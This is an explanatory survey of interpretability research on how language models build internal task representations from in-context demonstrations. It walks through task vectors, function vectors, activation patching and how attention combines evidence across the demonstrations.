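# How language models build task representations that are absent from any single input token

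## What it means for a task to be absent from every token

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task specified only in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The prompt typically contains a few demonstrations, which are pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a query, which is an input the model must complete. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a capable model continues with "Cairo". No token in that prompt means "capital of", yet the model produces a capital rather than a language or a currency. Since 2023, researchers have located internal states that carry information about which task the model is to perform. Any such state is a task representation.

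The claim that a task is "absent from every token" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of what a token is and how a model processes it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Transformers are the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The split differs between models: "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an example from *PatchLens* (2026). The model then maps each token to a vector, and a stack of layers refines these vectors in turn. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position:

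hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one token position after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention, and mₗ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers exchange information.

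Information crosses from one position to another only through attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. The output of one head at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W is a matrix that belongs to the head and stays the same for every text, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The shares add up to 1. If nearly all of the attention goes to one position, the head delivers a transformed copy of the vector there. If the attention spreads over many positions, the head delivers a mixture that matches none of them.

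Each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After a few layers, the residual stream at "Tokyo" may also hold information from its context, for example, that a country came just before and that an earlier pair looked similar. So a claim that something is absent from every token has to be about the tokens as they enter the model, before attention has mixed in information from earlier positions, rather than the vectors at those positions in a later layer, such as layer 15.

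### Reading a state versus changing it

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations (the vectors at given layers and positions) whether the examples in a prompt are about capitals or currencies. If the probe succeeds, the activations correlate with the task, but the model may not use the information the probe found.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark,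 and later layers used it. The researcher changed nothing else in the second run, so the overwritten activation must have caused the shift. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. For example, patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model stores the language of the text.

Information that a probe can read from an activation may have little effect on what the model does. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using eight simple tasks such as putting a word in capitals. The probes identified the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the last demonstration. Yet replacing the activation at that position with one from another task never made the model switch to that task, at any of its 28 layers. Zeroing out the activation at a middle layer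 did no harm either. The opposite can also happen. In the image models studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some middle-layer states changed the model's count of objects even though probes could read little about the count from those states.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that works. If two components each suffice for a behaviour, disabling one leaves the behaviour intact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active only when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the behaviour may depend on a state spread over several activations, or that the inserted value may not fit its new context. Redundancy probably explains part of Cheng and Zhang's null result. When they overwrote the activations at all the demonstrations' output tokens together, the model switched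 tasks in 94% of trials for one pair of tasks, though the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%. They also did not patch the last token of the prompt, where other researchers have had the most success.

### A prompt about numbers

The country prompt is ambiguous because Paris, Tokyo and Cairo are each the largest city of their country as well as its capital. The demonstrations fit both relations, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model applied. A cleaner example uses numbers, with the demonstrations 3→9, 4→16 and 6→36, the query 5, and only seven candidate rules. The table gives the output of each rule, with outputs that match a demonstration in bold.

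| Rule | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 6 | Query 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | **9** | **16** | **36** | 25 |
| times 3 | **9** | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| plus 6 | **9** | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| times 4 | 12 | **16** | 24 | 20 |
| plus 12 | 15 | **16** | 18 | 17 |
| times 6 | 18 | 24 | **36** | 30 |
| plus 30 | 33 | 34 | **36** | 35 |

Each of the three demonstrations fits three rules, but any two have only "square" in common, so any two are enough to identify the rule. The seven possible rules each give a different answer to the query, so you can tell from the answer which rule produced it. Neither 5 nor 25 appears in the demonstrations.

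This kind of ambiguity occurs in ordinary data. In *Instruction Induction* (2022), a single demonstration turns "The coffee is too hot" into "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain the letter T, or to list the three-letter words. In that paper, five demonstrations were usually enough to resolve such ambiguity. Adding demonstrations helps only if they differ in ways that rule out the other possible tasks. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang built prompts in which every demonstration was (0,0)→0, which fits addition, subtraction and multiplication no matter how often it is repeated.

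### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that no token names the task, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. The number prompt does not contain "square" or "multiply by itself". But a prompt can make its task obvious without naming it, as "bonjour → hello" does for translation from French to English. The claim becomes more interesting when the model's internal state points to a word that the prompt lacks. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) converted such states into the vocabulary words they most favoured. For translation prompts, these included "English" and "translate", which did not appear in the context.

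A stronger claim is that no single token or demonstration determines the task. Testing this requires purpose-built prompts with a known list of candidate rules. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which all the demonstrations but one fit two rules, for example "add the same token twice" and "double the number of tokens", and the remaining one identifies the correct rule only when compared with another demonstration. The model's answers then have to match the rules that the demonstrations still allow. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) provides a benchmark for this, an ideal learner that performs at chance until the examples single out a task and perfectly from then on. On the number prompt, which has seven candidate rules, this learner would be certain of the rule after the second demonstration.

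A real model may depart from this ideal because training biases it toward some rules. If it answered 25 after seeing only 3→9, one demonstration would have been enough, even though "times 3" and "plus 6" fit equally well. A logically ambiguous prompt therefore does not show that the model needed more than one demonstration. To test this, a researcher has to run the model on the demonstrations separately and in combination, and compare the answers.

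The third claim is that the state carrying the task inside the model is not a copy of any token's representation. Supporting it requires a patching experiment in which the two prompts share a rule but no content. Reading the prompt is not enough, and neither are the model's answers alone, since a model can sometimes answer correctly without any rule. If the query were 3 instead of 5, for example, the model could copy the earlier 9. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing the original source prompt with one that follows the same rule but uses entirely different tokens. Any effect that remains must come from something that does not depend on the particular tokens. In the number example, one could record a state on 7→49, 8→64, 10→100 with the query 12, and insert it into a prompt that holds only the query 5. If the model then answered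 25, it could not have copied that answer from the source prompt.

Even that result would not rule out that the state at the end of the prompt is a copy of one the model had already assembled at an earlier position, say at "64", where the two demonstrations seen so far already point to squaring. The task would still be absent from the token "64" as it entered the model. To rule out copying, researchers have to trace where the model combines information from the demonstrations. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that, in small transformers, an attention head averages information across the whole sequence, so the vector that carries the task first forms as a mixture. This finding does not show whether large models work the same way.

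### Fixed by the whole prompt and the weights

None of the three claims implies that the task comes from outside the prompt. A transformer's internal states are a deterministic function of the tokens, their order and the weights; chance enters only when a program draws the next token from the model's output probabilities. Hendel and colleagues write in-context learning as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

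where T is the transformer, S the set of demonstrations and x the query. A turns the demonstrations into a vector, and f applies that vector to the query. Both A and f are parts of the same network's computation.

The formula needs the weights because no finite set of demonstrations determines a function by itself. The rule x² + (x−3)(x−4)(x−6) also fits 3→9, 4→16 and 6→36, but it gives 23 for 5. A model that answers 25 does so because training has made squaring more likely than an unusual cubic. With other weights, the same prompt could specify another task. The claim that any two demonstrations leave only squaring holds for the seven listed rules, but a model's weights in effect supply its own list of candidate rules.

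In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts produce different states at the last token with probability 1. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. The last state therefore identifies the entire prompt, and a sufficiently elaborate decoder could in principle recover any fact about the prompt from it, including the task. So it is close to trivial that the state contains information about the task. The substantive findings are that this information takes a simple form and that the model uses it.

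### From copying to task-carrying vectors

Early explanations of in-context learning centred on copying. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which they had found in models with only two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They included "fuzzy" induction heads, which match tokens that are merely similar. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only as medium and correlational for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

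They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader measure than how well it learns tasks from demonstrations. Much of that improvement can come from repeated names and phrases. The number prompt is harder to solve by copying because 5 doesn't appear earlier, and copying from the nearest inputs, 4 and 6, would give the wrong answers, 16 and 36.

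In October 2023, two groups independently reported vectors that transfer a task from one prompt to another. Hendel and colleagues took the state at the last token of a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it into a prompt that held only a query. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) sought "causal features rather than just correlations" and built their vectors by adding together the average outputs of a few attention heads. Both groups tested their vectors by intervening on the model, which then performed tasks that the new prompt did not demonstrate.

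## Extracting a task from the activations as a vector

The formula T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)) separates reading the demonstrations from applying the result to the query, but a transformer doesn't ordinarily separate these steps. At the last token, the early layers can already use the query, and the late layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues had to separate the two steps themselves before they could test the formula. The models they used are now several generations old, but researchers still use the procedure as a baseline.

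### Overwriting the state at the last token

Their prompts joined each input to its output with an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". First, they replaced the real query with a dummy such as "Plum", ran the model, and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer L as the task vector. Because "Corn" was not in that prompt, the vector can't hold the answer for it. (Researchers also use "task vector" for a different object, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.)

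In the second step, the model received a zero-shot prompt, "Corn →", which contained the real query and an arrow but no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues replaced the arrow's state at layer L with the task vector, so the remaining layers had only the query and the vector to work with. They also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the real query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

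The layer L is the only free parameter. They chose it by measuring accuracy on a separate set of queries, and the best choice was a similar intermediate layer in every model, regardless of size.

The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families. They compared three conditions: the full prompt with demonstrations, the zero-shot prompt with the task vector, and the zero-shot prompt alone. The models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with demonstrations when the vector replaced them, but reached only 10–20% with the zero-shot prompt alone. For example, LLaMA 13B named the right capital 86% of the time with demonstrations, 84% with the vector and 17% with neither.

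The results behind these averages vary widely. When Pythia 2.8B translated from English to Spanish, accuracy fell from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector. GPT-J was better at finding the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (100%) than with demonstrations (86%). LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 96% of the time from the query alone, so its 98% with the vector is hardly evidence that the vector helped.

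If the vector stands for the task, it should not depend much on the particular demonstrations or on the dummy query. To check this, the researchers extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task lay closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

A vector that works in an otherwise empty prompt might still have little influence in a normal one, where later layers can attend to the demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of task A and overwrote the last token's state with a vector for task B, which takes the same inputs but requires different outputs.

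| Task A (demonstrated) | Task B (injected) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did task B, although every demonstration in the prompt showed task A. In the first row, at most 23% of the answers can have followed the demonstrations. Three pairs of tasks are a small sample, and overwriting the state also deletes any information about task A stored there. The results suggest only that, for these tasks, the later layers rarely use the demonstrations to work out the task again.

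### Adding up a few attention heads

The state at the last token contains everything the model has computed at that position, so a task vector taken from it may include much that is unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues wanted to know which components add the task information to that state. They first averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, after which GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then examined the attention heads to find a more effective vector.

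For each head j and task t, they averaged the head's output at the last token over a set of prompts Pₜ that demonstrate the task:

āⱼᵗ = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aⱼ(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

Here aⱼ(p) is what head j adds to the residual stream on prompt p. They used 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations.

To see whether a head matters, they ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt p̃, whose demonstrations have had their outputs mixed up so that they no longer show the task. They then replaced the output of that one head with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

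CIEⱼ(p̃) = f(p̃ | aⱼ := āⱼᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y. Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 after shuffled country–capital pairs, and 0.15 after the replacement. The effect is then 0.05. Averaging over the Mₜ shuffled-label prompts for each task, and then over all N tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

AIEⱼ = (1/N) Σₜ (1/Mₜ) Σ CIEⱼ(p̃)

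The largest value for any head in GPT-J was about 0.053, so no head restores the task by itself. Todd and colleagues therefore took the set H of heads with the highest values, now known as function vector heads, and added their averages together. The sum is the function vector:

vₜ = Σ āⱼᵗ, summed over the heads j in H

The set H is the same for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ. H contained 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. The averages can be summed across layers because all heads write to the same residual stream. The researchers added the sum to the last token's state at a single layer, about a third of the way through the model. When they instead added each head's average at its own layer, the results were about as good on most tasks.

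The next table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Added to the last token | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | average last-token state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | nothing | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
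| Llama 2 70B | nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Shuffled-label prompts are an easier test than zero-shot prompts because they still show the layout and the kind of answer wanted, such as a city name. This probably explains why GPT-J gets 39.1% on them without a function vector. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with a function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vector barely improved GPT-J's accuracy on a few tasks, including finding synonyms and matching athletes to their sports.

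Function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and their effect dropped to near zero about two thirds of the way through the model. A vector that directly raised the probability of certain words should work at least as well near the output, so the drop suggests that later layers must process the vector to produce an answer.

### What the percentages leave out

All these figures cover only queries that the model already answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers rather than how well the model does the task. Suppose a model answers 80% of queries correctly with demonstrations, and answers 57.5% of those correctly with the function vector instead. Its accuracy with the vector over all queries is then 46%, plus whatever it gets right among the other 20%.

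When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on GPT-J without the filter, accuracy on the main tasks changed little, falling slightly on a few. The filter would matter more on harder tasks. When GPT-J had to give the antonym of the last word in a list, its accuracy was only 25% with ten demonstrations, so the filter would discard three quarters of the queries. The function vector for that task scored 2% on the full set.

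Even when a model performs a task well from demonstrations, the extracted vector can miss most of what makes in-context learning work. Llama 2 70B translated the last word of a list into French 84% of the time with demonstrations, but only 13% of the time with the function vector, again on unfiltered queries.

### From demonstrations to ordinary sentences

To check whether the function vector depended on the question-and-answer format, Todd and colleagues first tried 20 other layouts with different labels and separators. On zero-shot prompts, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it. They then put the query word into ordinary sentences and let GPT-J continue, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token it generated. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared within the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capitals.

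| Start of the sentence | Function vector | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| The word "x", means | English to French | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| The word "x", means | capitalise | 5.6% | 94.3% |
| When I think of x, I usually | antonym | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| When I think of x, I usually | English to French | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| When you think of x, | country to capital | 7.4% | 72.4% |

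The vector can even override the task stated in the prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J gave the antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%. When x was "injure", for example, the model continued with "heal". This is a natural-language counterpart of the conflict test, because the prompt describes one task and the injected vector is for the opposite task.

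When given the translation vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued writing in French, although the demonstrations had shown only single words. The vector seems to represent something broader than the demonstrated task, perhaps closer to "write French".

### Newer models

In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) reran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which were released in 2024 and 2025. In all eight of their benchmarks, the model has to label a piece of text, for example by identifying the topic of a news item or whether a film review is positive. The prompts that included demonstrations had up to 30. The table shows average accuracy.

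| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 68.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 85.8% |

Both kinds of vector raise average accuracy in all three newer models, so the effect is not confined to the models of 2023, but it is much smaller here. Task vectors close 36–40% of the accuracy gap between the zero-shot prompt and the demonstrations, and function vectors close 3–17%. This is a fairer measure than the share of demonstration accuracy a model keeps, because zero-shot accuracy is already high when the model only has to choose among a few permitted labels. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, keeps 86% of its demonstration accuracy with its task vector, which is similar to the 2023 result, but it keeps 77% with the zero-shot prompt alone.

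The kind of task probably matters more here than the age of the model. Task vectors close 35% and 43% of the gap in the two Llama 2 models that Kwon and colleagues tested on the same benchmarks. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reran the original 18 word-level tasks on five older models and reports that task vectors close about 81% of the gap. Deciding whether a sentence is subjective may depend on the demonstrations in ways that one vector captures poorly.

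The function vector scores may also be too low because Kwon and colleagues used ten heads in every model. Todd and colleagues had chosen ten for GPT-J but used 20 for Llama 2 7B, which is close in size to the newer models.

Even so, task vectors also beat function vectors in the rerun on the 18 word-level tasks, by 75.8% to 48.2%. That seems to contradict the GPT-J results above, where the average last-token state did far worse than the function vector on zero-shot prompts. One likely reason is that Todd and colleagues added that state to the existing one, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the existing one, removing whatever the bare query had put there. Overwriting the whole state usually works better for making a model perform a task, but the function vector is more useful for explanation because it lets researchers trace the effect to a few specific heads.

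All of these experiments use open models because the methods need access to activations. It is unclear how well the results carry over to the strongest current models, which are closed.

### Judging a vector by more than its accuracy

Accuracy checks only whether the top answer is right. Suppose the demonstrations lead a model to call a review positive with 90% probability. One vector gives 85% and another 60%. Both produce the same answer, but the first reproduces the effect of the demonstrations much more closely. Kwon and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call d_NTP, for next-token probability:

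d_NTP = average over queries x of KL( P(· | S, x) ‖ P(· | x, v) )

The first distribution is the model's prediction with the demonstrations S in the prompt, and the second is its prediction with the vector v in their place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the example, it is about 0.01 for the first vector and 0.23 for the second.

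The measure, d_NTP, needs no correct labels. Kwon and colleagues computed it for four extraction methods, on four benchmarks and two models, with 20 random sets of demonstrations each. Lower d_NTP went with higher accuracy throughout, and most of the correlations were stronger than −0.6. The measure uses the model's behaviour with demonstrations as the ideal, including its mistakes, so it is suited to testing whether a vector captures in-context learning but is a poor guide to whether the vector makes the model more accurate.

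They then designed a method to lower d_NTP. For 256 unlabelled queries, they recorded the final-layer state with and without demonstrations, then fitted a matrix W to predict the difference between the two states from the state without demonstrations. For a new query, they add W h(x) to the zero-shot state h(x). This raised accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B to about 75%, compared with 70.8% for the task vector. The largest gain over the best earlier method was 9.2 percentage points, on Llama 2 13B.

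Kwon and colleagues add W h(x), which changes with the query, so they no longer use one vector per task. When they added a single fixed vector in the same place, accuracy fell to 55.7%, below that of the zero-shot prompt, and they conclude that the correction has to depend on the query. But they add it at the final layer, where function vectors also have almost no effect and no later layers remain to combine a fixed vector with the query. The fixed vector therefore probably failed because of where they added it. A fixed vector added at a middle layer can still lead to different answers for different queries, because later layers combine it with the query. The matrix W also has nearly 17 million entries in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it may not match anything the model computes during in-context learning.

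*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses "task operators" that both rescale each attention head's output and add something to it, so their effect depends on the state that the query has produced. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) picks the heads whose output on a task's prompts deviates most from what their average behaviour would predict, instead of searching over patches. It then builds the function vector from those deviations.

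### Choosing an answer and emitting it

Researchers can also train a vector directly to produce correct answers while keeping the model's weights fixed. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that these vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions. However, their success is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because it shows only that the model can respond to such a vector, not that it produces one itself while processing demonstrations.

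Training a vector can still reveal what it has to do. Ding and colleagues trained two vectors per task and added them to the token embeddings, before the first layer. They added the readout vector to the final token of the prompt and to the words just before it that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:", and the context vector to nearly everything else in the prompt. On the 18 word-level tasks, the pair averaged 91.5% over five older language models, slightly above the 90.8% those models reached with 15 demonstrations. The tasks of picking the first and the last item of a list use the same 200 test prompts, and with the matching pair of vectors every model got all 200 right on both tasks.

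To find out what each vector contributes, they tested the vectors on Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. They added the vectors one at a time, without retraining. On 1,000 prompts from each of two question sets, they checked whether the correct answer was the most probable of all the answers that occur in the task, and whether the model output it.

The context vector alone improved the model's choice among the possible answers, with the correct one ranking first on 10 and 14 percentage points more of the prompts. Yet the model output the correct answer only 0.3% and 10.5% of the time, because its most probable next token was usually not an answer. The readout vector alone made the model answer, and using both vectors gave the best results on both measures.

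On yes/no questions, Idefics2 with the readout vector alone wrongly answered "yes" to 45% of the questions whose answer was "no". Adding the context vector cut this to 26%, and the model still answered "yes" to about 80% of the questions where that was correct. When Ding and colleagues swapped in the wrong image, the probability of the correct answer fell more with the context vector than without it, so the vector made the answer depend more on the image.

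Nobody has yet shown that demonstrations produce separate states for choosing and emitting inside a language model. The researchers built the two-vector split into their method, and the tests that distinguish the two come from an image-and-text model. On the 18 text tasks, they showed only that two vectors do much better than one vector shared by all the tokens.

The distinction affects how to read the 2023 results. A model can fail on a zero-shot prompt because it has not identified the task, or because it gives a higher probability to a continuation that isn't an answer. For 15% of the prompts in the 18 text tasks, Ding and colleagues found that the correct first token ranked first at some late layer but not at the output. Some of the rise from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J may therefore come from getting the model to answer at all. This explanation fits the conflict test much less well, because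 the demonstrations there already show the model how to answer, and the injected vector still changes which task it performs.

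## How the examples are combined and where the task representation appears

Hendel's and Todd's groups extracted their vectors from the last token of the prompt, but the evidence about the task is in the demonstrations, and only attention can move it between positions. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how this evidence moves through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by cutting the connections between positions and measuring what the model could still do.

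### Cutting the links between positions

Each attention head computes a key and a value from the vector at each position. At the position that receives information, it also computes a query vector, which is different from the query at the end of the prompt. How closely the query vector matches each key determines the attention shares Aᵢⱼ, and the head sends the values to the receiving position in those proportions.

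To cut the link from position A to position B, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that B received from A with ones from a corrupted prompt, in every layer and head at once. All other positions still received A's real keys and values. The corrupted prompt had random words in place of the inputs and outputs but kept the separators, so B still received information that the prompt was a list of pairs, but no information directly from A about the task. Cutting a link blocks only the direct route, because information from A can still reach B through a third position.

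They used five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. First they kept only the links from each input to its own output, from each output to the last token, and from the query to the last token. Here, each demonstration separately provides evidence about the task, and the last token combines that evidence. They then restored some links between demonstrations, looking for a small set that recovered most of the model's accuracy. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

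| Task | All links | Aggregation only | With selected links between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word | 100% | 96% | none added |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalise | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

With aggregation alone, the model keeps at least 85% of its full accuracy on the first three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals. With the selected links, it keeps at least 90% on every task. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the one-point gain for the past tense is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gains on the last two tasks are far too large to be chance.

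Those two tasks depend on different links. For capitalisation, restoring the links among the outputs raised accuracy from 55% to 97%, while restoring those among the inputs had no effect. For capital cities, restoring the links among the inputs accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy from 41% to 81%.

With ten demonstrations, the circuits chosen on the 2B model also recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions. Larger models did not generally depend less on the extra links. Without these links, accuracy on capitalisation fell to 16% in the 9B model and 34% in the 27B model, although accuracy on the capitals task fell less than in the 2B model.

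Demonstrations exchange information mostly in the lower half of the network, and the last token aggregates this information mostly in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues used Todd's method to find the function vector heads for each task. Most of these heads carried information from the demonstrations' outputs to the last token, so the function vector comes largely from the aggregation step.

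### Sending the task without the words

An output token could carry information to the last token about the words in its demonstration, the types of those words, or the relation between them. To find out which the model uses, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the last token attends to at the output tokens with ones from other prompts, chosen to preserve some of these properties and change others.

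In the decisive test, the replacements came from different but valid demonstrations, such as "Montenegro → Podgorica" in place of "Moldova → Chisinau". Accuracy on the original query did not fall, even though the last token received nothing from the outputs actually in the prompt. The model therefore uses the task information from the output tokens, regardless of which words demonstrated the task. The output tokens' states may still encode those words, and a probe would probably find them, but later layers don't depend on them.

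Random words in the replacement prompt largely destroyed performance. In four of the five tasks, words of the right type in the wrong pairs, such as "France → London", did too. In the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy even when the replacement prompts matched athletes with the wrong sports. For this task, the model seems to need only the information that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports. This would explain why wrong answers in the demonstrations sometimes have little effect on accuracy.

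Replacing only the keys, or only the query vectors, with ones from other valid prompts changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. The last token therefore does not attend mainly to the demonstrations that resemble the query, which it would do if these heads were induction heads matching the query's words.

The links between demonstrations carry coarser information. In the capitals task, the links among inputs convey that the inputs are countries. When random words replaced the earlier inputs that the query could draw on, accuracy with three demonstrations fell from 79% to 58%, but when other countries replaced them, it was 80%. Knowing that the inputs are countries might help with an ambiguous input like "Georgia", which is also a US state. The links among outputs mainly convey the type of output, and sometimes the relation. Without this information, the model more often copied a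 word from the prompt.

### Adding up the demonstrations

Part of the same group then studied how the contributions combine at the last token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector v for each single prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts. They then recomputed it with the last token's attention restricted to the query and one demonstration i, which gave a vector vᵢ. Finally, they fitted

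v ≈ Σ wᵢ vᵢ, summed over the demonstrations i

with one weight wᵢ for each place in the prompt, the same for a whole batch of prompts. The weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance in v on average. When they injected the sum into zero-shot prompts, it had most of the effect of the original function vector.

Some of this follows from how attention works, because a head's output is a sum over positions. Restricting attention to demonstration i scales its share of the attention, αᵢ, up to 1 and gives an output vᵢ. The original output therefore equals Σ αᵢ vᵢ, ignoring the attention that goes to the query. Wang and colleagues tested their fit against a null hypothesis and concluded that it isn't trivial. The substantive finding is that the shares vary little enough, between prompts and between heads, for one fixed set of weights to work.

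In this sum, vᵢ can include information that demonstration i received from earlier demonstrations, because the restriction applies only to the last token. In a second version, the researchers also blocked attention between the demonstrations. The sum still fitted well, but the fitted weights changed, which suggests that attention between demonstrations affects how much each one counts.

This matters most when demonstrations point to different tasks. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs, like "put", don't change in the past tense, so those demonstrations fit copying just as well. The full model still reached 95% accuracy, but accuracy with aggregation alone fell to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the query.

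The exchange between demonstrations could help in two ways. The ambiguous demonstrations could take on the past-tense reading from the others, or the unambiguous ones could change so that they outweigh the rest. To test this, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what each group of outputs contributed to the last token. Replacing the contribution of the ambiguous outputs with states from a prompt full of ambiguous verbs had no effect, so those outputs did not need information from the other demonstrations. Replacing the contribution of the three unambiguous outputs with states from another past-tense prompt, one with no ambiguous verbs, cut accuracy from 90% to 46%.

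Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so their test can't show whether the unambiguous outputs pass on different information or receive more attention. Wang and colleagues varied keys and values separately. On prompts with twice as many ambiguous demonstrations as unambiguous ones, the function vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones even when the demonstrations could not exchange information. Exchanging information increased this difference in attention. It improved the function vector most consistently by changing how well keys matched query vectors, while changes in the values had more mixed effects. The unambiguous demonstrations therefore seem to have more influence mainly because they receive more attention.

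On ordinary prompts the exchange has nearly the opposite effect. It spreads attention more evenly, especially when there are ten demonstrations, whereas attention would otherwise concentrate on the most recent ones. So the earlier result that keys are interchangeable probably holds only when all the demonstrations show the task about equally clearly.

### Retrieving a label instead

In the capitals task, the answer comes from what the model learned in training, so the prompt only has to establish which relation to apply. When the labels are arbitrary, the prompt also has to show which inputs go with which labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which a complaint about a restaurant might be labeled "bar" and an account of a pleasant evening "foo". A model doesn't learn these pairings in training.

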